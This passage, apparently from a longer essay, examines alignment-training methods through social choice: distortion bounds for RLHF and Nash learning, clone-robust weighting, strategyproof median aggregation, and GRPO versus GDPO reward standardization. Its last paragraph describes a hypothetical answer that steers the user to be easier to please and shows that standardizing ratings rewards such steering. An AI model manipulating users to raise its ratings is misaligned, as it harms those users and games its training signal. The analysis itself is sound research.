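Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value such training can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability F(β(u(x) − u(y))), with the same β for everyone. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about

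D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. If users choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.60 and D about 2.34. For standard training that may move as far as it likes from the original model, the distortion is above D but no more than D², which is about 5.5 here. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves D exactly. It treats training as a game in which two players each try to give answers that people prefer to the other's.

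In practice, training keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this limit, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. Most of the comparisons involve c, which usually beats both a and b. Because of the minority, b wins against c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. The original model almost never gives c, and the trained model must stay close to it, so the only real options are a and b, and training favours b. The comparisons with c therefore determine the choice between a and b even though the model will hardly ever give c, just as plan v determined the choice between the other two plans on the range scale.

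These are worst cases. They also assume a common scale by giving everyone the same β, which treats a person who makes fewer mistakes as caring more. The theorems show how well a method maximizes the average on that scale, but they can't show that the scale is right.

Standard training also shares the Borda rule's sensitivity to copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method robust if adding an answer very similar to an existing one changes every score only slightly. They prove that standard training is not robust in this sense, even with unlimited comparisons.

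Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. For example, if the possible answers fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third corner is added, that corner and its copy have weights of 0.025 and 0.395 between them, while the other two corners fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that weighting each comparison by both answers' weights makes training robust to near-copies. The method resembles MacAskill's sizes for options and has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide what the full space of answers is and how to measure distance in it.

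Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the problem with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the original data, but art came first once the data included near-copies. With the weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. This is a single constructed case, and they say it doesn't show how common such copies are in practice.

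### Training that resists exaggeration

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who know how a method will use their comparisons. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In one example, the first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, and answer b has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, a has the higher total reward, 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, b has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.5, and the first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

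Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can bring the average reward close to zero even though nearly the maximum is possible. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing all such lies can also lower the average reward. With k raters, any method under which honesty is always each rater's best strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the highest possible average reward. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method either follows one rater, whom all the others may oppose, or chooses between two fixed answers, which may both be nearly worthless.

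The researchers' own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. For each feature, it estimates every rater's weight and takes the median. A rater above the median can't raise it by claiming a more extreme weight. To allow for estimation errors, the method then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), and the loss of average reward is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Both shrink to zero as the number of raters grows, provided the number of comparisons per rater grows much faster.

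This avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently, which turns one large choice into many one-dimensional ones. Also, the median is close to the average only when opinions are fairly evenly spread. In the college-admissions example, the median user doesn't want to read about grants.

### Standardizing several rewards

Many language models now learn from several reward scores at once, such as whether an answer is correct, well formatted and short enough. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Training subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely. When each answer has several scores, developers usually add them up before standardizing the total.

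Adding the rewards before normalizing them keeps whatever scales the designers chose. In one tool-calling task, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so correctness can count up to six times as much. Dividing the total by its standard deviation gives every question about the same influence on training, however much the total rewards of its answers differ, but it doesn't change the balance between correctness and format.

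*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then standardizes the sum across the whole batch of questions. The first step is variance scaling with a mean of zero. Its option set is the few answers the model has just written to one question, so the scale is narrow and training recomputes it for every question.

Suppose a model writes two answers and there are two pass-or-fail tests, each with its own reward. If one answer passes one test and the other passes neither, GRPO and GDPO both score them at 0.71 and −0.71. If one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither, GRPO gives the same scores, but GDPO gives 1.41 and −1.41 before its final step.

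In five runs of the tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. In mathematics, it raised accuracy on AIME competition problems by up to 6.3% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and kept more answers within the length limit. Adding the rewards without dividing by a standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness on the tool-calling task, but the format score failed to converge. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains a model to be accurate while producing many words at once, reports that removing the separate standardization made learning noisier and slower and lowered peak performance. When every reward improves, as in Liu's comparisons, the result is better however the rewards are scaled, so these gains are good evidence for the training method but can't show that variance scaling weighs the goals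 correctly.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, defends standardizing each reward separately, arguing that adding the rewards first gives the same signal to any two answers with equal totals and so discards information about trade-offs. But if the designer wants the highest total, such answers should get the same signal. Separate standardization breaks the tie according to which test happens to split the group's answers less evenly into passes and failures.

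For example, suppose that four of eight answers are correct and seven are well formatted. The standard deviation is 0.50 for correctness and 0.33 for format, so a formatting mistake lowers the normalized score about one and a half times as much as a wrong answer does. A wrong, well-formatted answer then scores higher than a correct, badly formatted one, although their raw totals are equal. If only four answers were well formatted, the two would tie. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore describes GDPO's normalization as a hidden form of reward weighting.

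Designers who want one goal to take priority can add explicit weights, but Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes for the easiest reward whatever its weight. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one had reached a threshold worked better. For example, a model gets no reward for a short answer unless the answer is also correct. At least below the threshold, gains on the easy goal can't make up for losses on the harder one, so the harder goal takes priority.

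If an answer could change the user, standardizing ratings within a group of answers wouldn't remove the gain from steering. Suppose three of four answers are rated 0.60, while the fourth makes the user slightly easier to please and is rated 0.64. Standardizing gives each of the three −0.58 and the fourth 1.73. These values would be the same if the fourth had been rated 1.00, so within that group, steering that raises the rating slightly is encouraged as much as steering that raises it a lot.
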